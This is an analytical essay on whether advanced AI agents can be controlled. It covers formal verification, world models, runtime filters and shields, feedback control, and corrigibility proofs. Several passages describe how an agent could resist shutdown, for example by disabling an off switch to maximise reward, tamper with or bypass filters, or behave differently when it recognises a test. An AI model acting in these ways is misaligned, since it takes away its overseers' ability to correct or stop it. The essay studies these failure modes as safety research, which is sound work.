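If an agent persuades a technician to install a different kernel, the old kernel never violates its specification. The persuasion happens outside the computer, as would most of the harm people fear from advanced agents. A proof about code can cover everything a program sends to a screen, a network or a motor. To prove anything about what happens next, people also need a mathematical description of the part of the world those outputs affect.

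### Where the agent ends

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its program commands full braking whenever its sensor reports an obstacle within 50 metres. An engineer can prove this from the code alone, because the rule only relates a sensor reading to a command. Passengers care about something else, namely whether the car stops before it reaches the obstacle. If the computer takes half a second to react, and the brakes then reduce the speed by *b* metres per second every second, a car moving at speed *v* travels

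*v*/2 + *v*²/(2*b*)

metres before it stops. On a dry road with *b* = 5, this is 50 metres, which is just enough. On ice with *b* = 1, it is 210 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 64 km/h. The program follows its rule in both cases.

Jilk places an agent's outermost boundary at the points where sensor signals have just become data and where commands are still data. Within that boundary, people can state exact rules and sometimes prove that the agent obeys them. Everything outside it is a consequence, and determining which outputs lead to acceptable consequences requires a model of the world. Physics allows only limited prediction, partly because tiny differences in a starting state can grow quickly. An agent that deals with people also requires psychological and sociological models, which Jilk considers far less successful.

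Developers can make a proof easier by drawing the boundary further inside the agent, but then the proof covers even less. Jilk imagines a component that outputs only "good" or "bad" to indicate which kind of action the agent chooses. The specification accepts only "good", so the developers write a component that always outputs "good", and the proof is trivial. It shows that the agent always chooses "good", but the rest of the code determines what the agent does.

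More serious designs put a verified decision-making component between unverified perception software and unverified software that carries out actions. In the car, an engineer could prove that this component chooses to brake whenever its input indicates a pedestrian ahead. If the vision software misclassifies the pedestrian as a shadow, the component still meets its specification and the car doesn't brake. Jilk objects that such proofs verify intentions rather than actions. They still rule out one cause of accidents, and Jilk accepts that they can be useful in narrow, regulated domains.

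One of Jilk's examples is an agent with the rule "never kill a human". Even if the agent can always tell humans from other things, its developers must still define "kill". They could list ways of killing, such as shooting and poisoning, but the list will never be complete. If the agent gains from someone's death, it can find a method that isn't on the list, such as cancelling a delivery of insulin. The developers could instead forbid it to cause a human's death, but then they have to define "cause". An agent that sends out a delivery van slightly raises the chance of a fatal accident. If it counts as causing any death that results, it can never send a van without risking a violation. If only the deaths it expected count, the rule is about the agent's beliefs, and a proof of compliance is again a proof about intentions.

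Jilk concludes that absolute guarantees of good outcomes are impossible, because they would need a complete model of the world. This is right, but a useful proof can need much less than a complete model. The car's designer only has to know how slippery roads can get, not how slippery each road is. If *b* is never below 1 and the sensor sees 50 metres ahead, a car that stays below 34 km/h can always stop before hitting a stationary object.

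### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most developed proposal for proofs about outcomes relies on cautious models of this kind. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They represent the agent as a policy, which gives the probability of each action after each history. The other parts work as follows:

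| Part | What goes in | What comes out | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A state of the world and an action | A set of probability distributions over the next state and observation | Possible speeds and positions a moment after a brake command |
| Safety specification | A policy and a world model | A number from 0 to 1 | The lowest probability, in any case the model allows, that the car hits nothing |
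| Verifier | A policy and a world model | A range for that number, or an estimate of it | Between 0.9999 and 1 |

The world model returns a set of distributions because its designers may not know the right one. If they know only that *b* is between 1 and 8, for example, the verifier has to consider every value in that range. The system has a guarantee if the verifier's result is within acceptable limits. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set those limits by collective deliberation. The world model must also cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

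None of this requires anyone to understand the agent. A neural network can propose a plan, and the system can carry it out only if the verifier shows that it meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low levels | A middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
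| Specification (0–7) | None, or people's intuitive judgments | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier of at least level 8, which can determine after a finite time how much it has left to cover. At the top level for world models, the specification must hold in every possible world. It therefore can't depend on how slippery roads are or on anything else outside the agent, so in practice it is a rule about outputs, like the 50-metre braking rule. Level 4 is more demanding because it requires a proof that the world model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

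Their plan for a self-driving car shows how the parts would fit together. The specification is a rulebook that ranks its rules, so the more important ones take precedence in a conflict. The world model is a set of scenarios covering the car's components, the road, the weather, and the people and vehicles nearby. Experts write some of it, and the rest comes from data. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system with weaker assumptions and a smaller set of safety rules takes over, because switching off a moving car would be dangerous.

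Nobody can write a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Sanjit Seshia and colleagues argued in 2022 that engineers can still write a specification for a self-driving car as a whole. They can define a collision by the positions of the car and the person, without defining correct vision. A proof that collisions are rare would still need an assumption about how often the vision software overlooks people, and the evidence for that assumption comes from testing.

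People's behaviour is even harder to model than their appearance. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should give a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must consider, rather than predict what each person will do. Suppose the model lets pedestrians move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. On a dry road at 72 km/h, the car needs 4.5 seconds to stop, and a pedestrian can cover 13.5 metres in that time. The car would have to slow down for anyone within 13.5 metres of its path, which on a city street is nearly everyone. At 18 km/h, the distance shrinks to 4.5 metres. The car would have to drive much more slowly to keep the guarantee, which would still fail if someone ran faster than 3 metres per second.

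A designer who finds this too restrictive can accept some probability that the model is wrong. If that probability is at most *ε* at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With one step per second and an *ε* of one in a million, this bound is 92% for a day but only 7% for a month. The bound is pessimistic because an error in the model need not cause an accident. Still, raising it to 99% for a year requires an *ε* below about one in three billion.

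By the earlier formula for testing, establishing this with 99% confidence takes about 460 years of driving without an error in the model, or under six months for a fleet of 1,000 cars. That is feasible, but it means the proof has not replaced testing. The value of *ε* must also hold for the actions the agent chooses. An agent that searches for plans that look safe in the model may choose the very plans the model is wrong about.

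### Machines that demand proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building such guarantees into physical machines with "provably compliant hardware". Chips, drones and laboratory equipment would run only proof-carrying code, as Necula and Lee's kernel did. Secure components would check each proof before the machine acted, and would erase their cryptographic keys if they detected tampering.

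In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and release it from drones. Every stage would involve a machine that requires a proof. Design software would withhold any design that was not provably safe for humans, AI chips would not run uncertified programs, and DNA synthesizers and drones would not operate without the required proof.

Some of these checks are much easier than others. A chip can check whether a program comes with a valid proof, because both are data, but whether a virus is safe for humans depends on human bodies. Tegmark and Omohundro anticipate the objection that nobody can yet specify "Don't harm humans", and reply that proofs of simpler properties would help a lot. Their examples include AI hardware that stops working after an expiry date, that works only in permitted places, or that needs a steady supply of digital tokens,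 so that people can shut it down by withholding them.

Even these simple properties depend on the physical world. A chip that is allowed to run only in certain places has to rely on a satellite receiver for its location, and an attacker can fake satellite signals. The proof shows only that the chip stops when the receiver reports a forbidden location, and that report may be wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using several sensors to check one another and developing formal models of tampering, but they list both as research problems. They also mention an attack in which a capacitor hidden in a chip slowly charges and then opens a back door. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already compromised some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware.

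Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless argue that proof is probably the only way to control advanced AI, because even a superintelligence "can't do what is provably impossible". They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems and implies that any statement true in every situation the axioms allow can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

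Inferring from a missing safety proof that a violation can happen works if the axioms describe the computer completely and nothing outside it matters. For a machine in the physical world, a missing proof shows only that the axioms allow a violation. For example, without an axiom about road surfaces, nobody can prove that a car will stop in time, even if the car stays in a hot desert and will never meet ice. A false axiom is more dangerous than a missing one. With a false axiom that all roads are dry, it may be possible to prove that the car will never hit a stationary obstacle, even though it could slide into one on an icy road.

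They also expect people to deploy ordinary programs rather than neural networks, with AI tools extracting the programs from what networks have learned. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives a toy example in which an automated tool studied a black-box system that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code that did the same. A proof in Dafny then showed that the code adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. Extraction like this could help verify code, but addition can be specified exactly without referring to anything in the physical world.

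### How much of the world a model can cover

DNA synthesis is a harder case than driving. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system that would accept a DNA sequence only after verifying that its risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound. The system's world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. They point out that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because a molecule's toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

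Biologists are very far from having such a model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single bacterial cell stripped down to a minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated. A simulation also needs a starting state. When researchers mapped one cubic millimetre of a human brain in 2024, about a millionth of the whole, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

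A cautious verifier could reject every sequence on a list of known pathogens without simulating a body. Dalrymple and colleagues count DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier near-term goals. This rule restricts only the synthesizer's outputs, and it doesn't cover new pathogens. The verifier could instead accept only sequences that biologists know to be harmless, but that would exclude much of the research that people need a synthesizer for. Even then, someone might join two harmless pieces into a dangerous one.

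Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI could seriously threaten humanity only if it could make complicated plans that reliably work, and that if such an AI is possible, so are sufficiently accurate world models. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker's model has to be right about only one plan, while a verifier's has to be right about every plan it approves. But the verifier can reject any plan whose effects it can't bound. The amount of useful work this leaves for the AI will vary by domain.

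They also reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good reason to build world models, though the guarantee still holds only if the assumptions are true.

Bridges are an encouraging precedent. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering eventually cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Engineers did this with approximate models and safety margins, without proving that any bridge was harmless. Controlling an advanced agent is harder in one respect, because the agent or a malicious user might deliberately look for conditions that the engineers overlooked. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification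 as part of a portfolio of methods but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

Guarantees can also be easier to obtain if they only have to last for a short time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system operate for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. The verifier then does not have to predict the distant future. This works well for a car, whose collisions follow quickly from its actions. It works less well for a DNA synthesizer, because someone could store a virus made with it until long after the period ends.

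### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple directed at first. The programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* by Nora Ammann (May 2026), says the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams would develop methods for providing such guarantees.

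The programme then changed its plans twice. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) why the programme had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for the project. General models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who later took over as director, writes that the £18 million set aside for this work went to mathematical tools instead.

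ARIA next cancelled the second phase of projects in which AI would help run physical systems. The projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat access. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time.

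The applications now focus on cybersecurity. By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2026) says formal methods provide proof that a system's behaviour "is confined to its specification", which is a claim about software rather than outcomes. Such proofs have a good record. Ammann cites an earlier American military research programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

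There is much less to report about physical systems. ARIA highlights a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes, and identified promising uses for AI. It is now working with companies to build and test AI systems for these uses, but this is still some way from an AI running a supply chain under a proven safety bound. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and physical systems remain on its longer-term agenda. The reasons given for the changes are the pace of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, not evidence that world models don't work.

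### What people can prove about an agent's effects

Engineers can already prove some things about physical outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues say formal safety specifications are routine in designing automatic controllers, where proofs can show that a robot avoids collisions with a certain probability or that a drone stays within a safe region. These properties concern a few measurable quantities, such as position and speed, and engineers know roughly how fast each can change. Similar proofs could show that an advanced agent stays within a limit on how fast it drives a vehicle or how much of a drug it delivers through a pump, as long as the hardware works as specified and the physical model is accurate.

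Harm is much harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition in which each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility that represents what is normal. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose an agent recommends a drug that leaves a patient at 0.4, when another drug would have led to 0.8. If the default is 0.7, the recommendation caused harm. If the patient was so ill that the default is 0.3, the same recommendation did not cause harm, even though the other drug would have been much better.

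To prove that an agent never causes harm in this sense, people would have to agree on utilities and defaults for everyone it might affect. They would also need a model of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition "just a starting point". Ammann mentions another kind of specification, which limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. This specification doesn't require choosing a default utility, but an agent that watches a patient choke without calling for help would satisfy it.

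Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour through software, data and rules face fundamental limits, not just practical ones. The examples above support the narrower conclusion that nobody today can prove that an agent with open-ended tasks causes no harm, because nobody has an adequate specification of harm or an adequate model of everything the agent might affect.

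This supports premise 2 better than Rice's theorem does, at least for guarantees about harm. Engineers can avoid undecidability by writing simpler programs, but that doesn't make the world easier to model. They can make the modeling easier by restricting what the agent can affect. If an agent can only adjust a pump between two fixed rates, engineers have few effects to consider, whereas the effects of an agent that can write to anyone depend on what each reader does with the message.

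## Whether control requires a guarantee in advance

According to premise 3, controlling an agent requires a guarantee of its behaviour in advance. A guarantee isn't enough for control, because the specification can be wrong. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order medicines, and its developers prove that it always reorders a drug when less than a week's supply remains. If the manufacturer then recalls the drug because of contamination, the agent will go on ordering it. If the developers also left no way to overrule the agent, the staff can't control it despite the guarantee, which implies that nothing they tell the agent will make it stop.

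Control does not require a guarantee about the agent either. No algorithm can decide, for every delayed-harm agent, whether it is safe, but a runtime filter can block the harmful act when the agent proposes it.

### Filters that wait for the action

Jilk calls such a filter a "deontological governor" because it judges actions by rules and not by their consequences. It receives the history so far and the agent's proposed next action. If the action would keep the history within the acceptable set *G*, the governor lets it through. Otherwise it substitutes an action that would. If there are finitely many possible actions, it can find one by trying them all. Once people have verified the governor, they don't have to verify it again when the agent learns or developers change the agent's code. They do have to revise the governor's rules if the agent's sensors or motors change.

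In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) prove that monitoring a program while it runs can enforce rules that no inspection beforehand can. One of their rules forbids programs to write to the part of a disk that a computer needs in order to start. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do this. A monitor can still enforce the rule on every program by stopping any that is about to write there, because this requires checking only the program's next step and not predicting everything it will do.

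A defender of premise 3 could reply that the filter supplies the guarantee, because the agent and the filter together form a system that provably never breaks the rule. This is true if someone has proved the filter correct, so a system can have a guarantee even if it contains an agent that nobody can verify. But a working filter blocks the harmful act whether or not anyone has proved that it will. Control is an ability, and people can have it without knowing in advance that the filter will work.

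Hamlen and colleagues also show that a monitor whose only power is to end programs cannot enforce a rule that programs must never end. Other violations can be detected, but too late to correct them. In one example, a service lends a program a resource that the service can't take back. When the program signals that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another program. If the first program then uses the resource again, the monitor detects the violation but can't undo the second loan. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, before the second loan, whether the first program will ever use the resource again, which is undecidable.

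Changing the information a program receives can sometimes enforce a rule that a monitor can't. Hamlen and colleagues consider a rule that a program must behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file didn't exist. A monitor can't enforce this, because it would have to compare what the program does with what it would have done without the file. But someone can alter the program so that every list of files it receives omits the secret one. The altered program complies, and nobody has to find out whether the original would have violated the rule.

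### Shields that plan ahead

Some actions do no harm themselves but leave no safe way to continue. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so a filter that intervened only at the last metre would act too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with a filter called a shield. It is designed for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

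In their main example, an agent learns to run a hot-water tank on little energy, without knowing at first how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to one litre flows out each second, and between one and two litres flow in while a valve is open. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add six litres before the agent can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by three litres, so when the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least four litres. Otherwise the agent can experiment freely.

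The shield's designers find these limits by treating the problem as a game against the environment:

1. They list all the states that satisfy the specification.
2. They remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the list, if the environment responded in the worst way their model allows.
3. They repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

Every remaining state has at least one action that is certain to lead to another remaining state, and the shield permits only such actions. The specification for the tic-tac-toe program also had to exclude positions in which the opponent threatens two lines at once. The game for the water tank has 602 states.

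Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification whatever the agent learns. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, according to the model, no later actions could be sure to prevent a violation. The proof assumes that the model includes everything the real environment can do. If three litres a second could flow in, for example, the tank might overflow. But the model can leave out a great deal, including the heater, and its designers need to know only the limits on how fast people use water, not when they will use it.

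*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) is about shields that guarantee safety with a certain probability in environments where each action can have several possible results. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about shields that use a learned model of the environment.

### What a filter needs

Jilk's governor, the shield, and the filter that Melo and colleagues add to a neural network all depend on the same conditions:

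- An algorithm can tell which actions the rule forbids.
- The filter can recognize a harmful action when the agent proposes it.
- A safe substitute is always available.
- The agent cannot alter or bypass the filter.

The delayed-harm agent is easy to filter if its harmful act is something like a command to open a locked valve. Harm is much harder to recognize when an agent has open-ended tasks. A filter can block any payment above a fixed sum, but it may be unable to detect whether a page of financial advice will ruin its reader. It could reject every message it cannot classify reliably, but this would make the agent less useful.

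Safe substitutes also depend on the task. An agent that writes letters can always leave one unsent, but an agent that flies a plane can't do nothing, so its filter needs a backup controller that can land the plane. As for the last condition, Jilk notes that the rules must forbid tampering with the governor, which may make them harder to compute. Engineers can reduce this problem by running the filter on separate hardware that receives nothing from the agent except its proposed actions.

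### Predicting a choice and judging an action

*Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) appears to rule out such filters. It concludes that no "ethical governor" can always tell whether one robot's action towards another is ethical, even if the governor isn't an algorithm.

In their model, robots can read one another's programs and states, and one robot can send another an instruction. An observer has a module that receives both robots' programs, along with the second robot's state and situation. It must say whether the first robot's instruction will be ethical. Suppose that in some situation "go left" is an ethical instruction and "go right" is not. A programmer could write a robot that does the following when it meets another robot in that situation:

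1. It asks the module whether a robot with the other robot's program would send an ethical instruction here.
2. If the module answers "yes", it sends "go right".
3. If the module answers "no", it sends "go left".

When this robot meets a copy of itself, the module's answer is about the robot's own choice, and either answer is wrong. The proof doesn't use the halting problem, so it also applies to robots with limited memory.

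The argument assumes that the module works out the robot's choice from the robot's program, that it always answers "yes" or "no", and that the robot can consult it. A runtime filter doesn't meet the first assumption, because it reads the instruction after the robot has chosen. By assumption, "go left" is ethical in this situation and "go right" is not, whichever robot sends it, so a filter could distinguish them with a table of two entries. The robot could consult this filter without making it wrong, since the verdict depends only on the instruction. The theorem is therefore a limit on predicting what robots will do, and it doesn't show that filters are impossible.

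The proof also does not apply to a module that may answer "don't know", and the observer can treat that answer as a rejection. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann themselves suggest that designers could limit which programs robots may run.

### Correcting disturbances without predicting them

People can also let an agent's behaviour drift slightly and then correct it. Engineers call this feedback and study it in control theory, which Yampolskiy cites as evidence that AI is uncontrollable. Two central concepts in control theory are controllability, which means that control signals can move a system from any state to any other, and observability, which means that a system's outputs reveal its internal state. Some systems lack one or both, but many have both, and engineers have to check each system.

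Neither property is necessary for keeping a system within limits. A heater can't cool a room below the outdoor temperature, so it can't bring the room to every possible state. Its thermostat also can't distinguish between heat from the sun and heat from guests. The heater and thermostat can still keep the room at about 20 degrees on a winter day.

A ship that drifts off course shows how this kind of control works. Let *x<sub>t</sub>* be its distance from the course in metres after *t* minutes, with positive numbers for one side and negative numbers for the other. During the next minute, the helmsman moves the ship by *u<sub>t</sub>* and the wind moves it by *d<sub>t</sub>*, so

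*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *x<sub>t</sub>* + *u<sub>t</sub>* + *d<sub>t</sub>*.

If the helmsman always steers back by the distance just measured, then *u<sub>t</sub>* = −*x<sub>t</sub>* and *x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *d<sub>t</sub>*. The ship is then off course only by the distance the wind pushed it in the last minute. If the wind can push it at most 5 metres a minute, the ship stays within 5 metres of its course, whereas without steering it could be 5 kilometres away after 1,000 minutes. The helmsman never has to predict the wind, and the bound would hold even if an opponent chose every gust.

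The 5-metre bound is a guarantee that depends on knowing how strong the wind can get. If nobody knows this, the helmsman can still steer by the same rule and keep the ship just as close to its course. Nobody can then say in advance how close that will be, so the helmsman has control without a guarantee.

The helmsman needs accurate measurements and a rudder strong enough to undo a minute's drift. An error of up to 2 metres in each measurement would raise the bound to 7 metres. Feedback also can't make the deviation zero. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby points out that a regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect, because if it removed every error it would no longer receive information about the disturbances. Small deviations matter little for a ship in open water, but if a harm must not happen even once, people have to prevent it with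 a filter or some other barrier.

### The good regulator theorem and the law of requisite variety

Yampolskiy also relies on a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, usually summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". On this view, people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model one.

The theorem is much narrower than the summary. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it as a claim about the simplest optimal regulator, where "optimal" means making the outcome as predictable as possible. Such a regulator must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, roughly a simplified copy in which many states of the system can correspond to one state of the regulator. The original version also assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state. People who only want to keep an agent within limits don't need an optimal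 regulator, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Even an excellent regulator may contain very little that resembles a model. The helmsman's rule uses the ship's distance from its course but no information about the weather. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with "apparently no model in sight". They prove a broader theorem that an outside observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, though the model the observer attributes to it may be trivial. Neither theorem implies that people must understand how a superintelligence thinks to limit what it does.

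Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns the number of responses a regulator needs. Suppose an opponent can make 12 moves, the regulator has three responses, and the same response to two different moves always leads to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome from only one move, so at most three of the 12 moves can end in the same outcome, and there must be at least four outcomes. In general, *D* moves and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, the regulator needs at least as many responses as the opponent has moves.

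Yampolskiy uses Ashby's law of requisite variety to argue that a superintelligence faces nearly infinite possibilities, so it needs an enormous variety of responses to act safely, and limiting its outputs would take this variety away. But the law only sets a minimum number of responses. It doesn't imply that the system needs harmful ones.

The law also gives little reason to think that people cannot stop an agent. Its main assumption does not hold for an off switch, because one response leads to the same outcome whatever the agent was doing. People who set limits on an agent also usually accept many different outcomes within those limits. The law does help explain why steering an agent through a complicated task is harder than stopping it, since good steering requires different responses to different mistakes.

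### Definitions that make control impossible

Some arguments that AI cannot be controlled depend on the definition of control. Yampolskiy, for example, argues that none of his four kinds of control, from explicit to delegated, provides both safety and control with certainty.

Yampolskiy argues against delegated control, under which an AI decides for itself what is good for people. He considers Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", and replies that these improved people would differ so much from existing people that the AI would be serving someone else. He thinks the two intermediate kinds of control only trade some safety for some authority.

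No arrangement gives people both complete authority and complete safety. A driver who can stop a car on the highway can also cause a crash, yet people still say that drivers control their cars. Yampolskiy also accepts that a compromise between control and autonomy could be very beneficial, with "only a limited degree of risk". If control means the ability to keep behaviour within set limits, a system based on that compromise could be under control.

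He argues against explicit control, under which an agent follows orders literally, with the order "Disobey!", which the agent violates whatever it does. If the order refers to itself, no behaviour complies with it, so the failure is due to the order and not the agent. A perfectly obedient human assistant would fail in the same way. In Jilk's terms, the order isn't viable, because it leaves no acceptable action. A passenger who shouts "Disobey!" at a car can still stop it by pressing the brake.

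A commenter on von Wendt and Ellen's summary of the paper objects that its arguments are mainly about "grossly non-central semantics", and that it criticizes the two extreme kinds of control, then dismisses everything in between without showing that no intermediate kind could work. This seems a fair criticism of the argument from the four kinds of control, though the paper's other arguments need separate answers.

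Haider (2024), in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Under this definition, a single unpredictable action rules out complete control. But prediction and control are different abilities, and people can control some aspects of a system's behavior without predicting everything it does. For example, nobody can predict every move of a chess program that plays better than they do, but a simple filter can ensure that all its moves are legal.

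Haider concludes that people should give up on complete control and instead manage risk, for example by monitoring AI systems as they run, detecting unexpected behaviour, and having people intervene. Since these are ways of keeping an agent within limits, Haider and the critics of premise 3 disagree largely about whether to call them control and whether they are good enough.

### Agents that accept correction

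Filters and off switches are more reliable if the agent doesn't resist them. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction, including being shut down. An agent with an ordinary goal may have a reason to resist. Suppose completing a task is worth 1 to an agent, being switched off first is worth 0, and there is a 10% chance that people will switch it off. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 on average and disabling it is worth 1, so an agent that maximizes average value will disable it.

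Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a definition of corrigibility from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from asking, doesn't try to bring about its own shutdown, builds only successors that also respect shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Nayebi then gives the agent five goals, in order of priority:

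1. defer to people;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

In the simplest case, which has only one round, the agent can disable the switch and act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or turn the agent off. Nayebi proves that if the higher goals have sufficiently large weights, the best policy is always to wait. For example, suppose that with only two goals, waiting adds 100 points, not waiting subtracts 100, and the task adds between −1 and 1. Waiting then scores at least 99 and disabling the switch at most −99, so the agent waits no matter how sure it is that it knows best. Nayebi contrasts this design with systems that combine everything in one learned reward, but the weighted total is also a single number, so the protection in this game comes from the large differences between the weights.

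The second goal addresses a weakness in an idea Soares and colleagues had considered, which was to make an agent indifferent to being shut down. Haider explains that such an agent won't make even a small sacrifice to keep its switch working, so it may let the switch fail or build successors without one. An agent that values the switch has a reason to maintain it. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) reports a similar effect from a different design, a safety layer that gives arbitrarily advanced utility-maximizing agents an incentive to protect its main parts. The proof applies to a large set of "non-hostile universes", and Holtman warns that in hostile ones, strong enough forces could break the safety features.

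These proofs are about agents with certain goals, and someone still has to build an agent that has those goals. Nayebi allows for imperfect training. If the agent's learned score always stays close to the intended one, and the agent nearly maximizes the learned score, then the probability of a violation in the one-round game is small. A further theorem extends this kind of bound to many rounds and to agents that create successors. But the one-round theorem requires the two scores to be close even in situations that didn't occur in training. Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining problem is "data coverage and generalization", that is, whether what the agent learned carries over to new situations.

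There is some reason to doubt that current training makes models accept correction reliably. Models may act differently when they recognize a test, so a model that accepts correction in tests may not always do so elsewhere.

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility after an attacker has modified it. But an efficient randomized check is possible for a limited number of steps.

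### When greater capability defeats correction

Yampolskiy holds that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. But control also depends on what an agent can affect. A chess program can play far better than its owner and still affect nothing except the board. Correction fails when an agent's effects become too large or too fast for people to undo, or when the agent gains influence over the information and equipment they use to correct it.

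Speed is especially important if the effects grow by themselves. Suppose that the helmsman's measurements arrive ten minutes late. The helmsman can allow for past steering but not for the wind since the last measurement, so the ship could be up to 11 × 5 = 55 metres off course. Now suppose that any deviation also doubles every minute unless the helmsman corrects it. With immediate measurements, the ship would still stay within 5 metres. With the ten-minute delay, the bound is

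5 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 10,235 metres.

A delay in correcting mistakes may be only a nuisance, but it could be disastrous if an agent acts much faster than people can review its actions and its mistakes lead to further mistakes. People could respond by slowing the agent down, limiting how much it can do between reviews, or automating some of the corrections.

Greater capability also makes harm harder to recognize. The people who write a filter's rules can forbid only the kinds of harm they think of, and a more capable agent can find effective actions that they didn't consider. Some of these could be harmful even if the agent never interferes with the filter and doesn't want to cause harm.

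People may also lose the ability to stop an agent because they depend on it. Yampolskiy quotes a warning that people could become so dependent on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". The off switch would still work, but using it would no longer be safe. A hospital can avoid this on a small scale by keeping staff who know how to order medicines without the agent.

Premise 3 is most plausible for irreversible harm. If an agent can cause such harm in a single step, correcting the agent afterwards is too late, so people need good grounds for confidence before it acts. They can have those grounds without a proof about the agent itself, by using a filter that blocks the action or by never giving the agent access to the equipment it would need.

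## Whether anything short of certainty counts as control

Filters, shields and feedback all leave some risk. If premise 4 is true, and control short of a guarantee is not enough, then they are inadequate for advanced agents however well they work. Yampolskiy holds that anything less than 100% safe AI "is not a sufficient level of safety in the domain of existential risk". He also predicts that society won't tolerate partial safety in such capable machines, even if they make fewer mistakes than people.

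Saying that there is "no such thing as partial safety" confuses an outcome with its probability. Humanity either survives or it doesn't, but its chance of surviving can be anything from 0 to 1. A parachute also either opens or fails, but one that fails once in a million jumps is much safer than one that fails once in ten.

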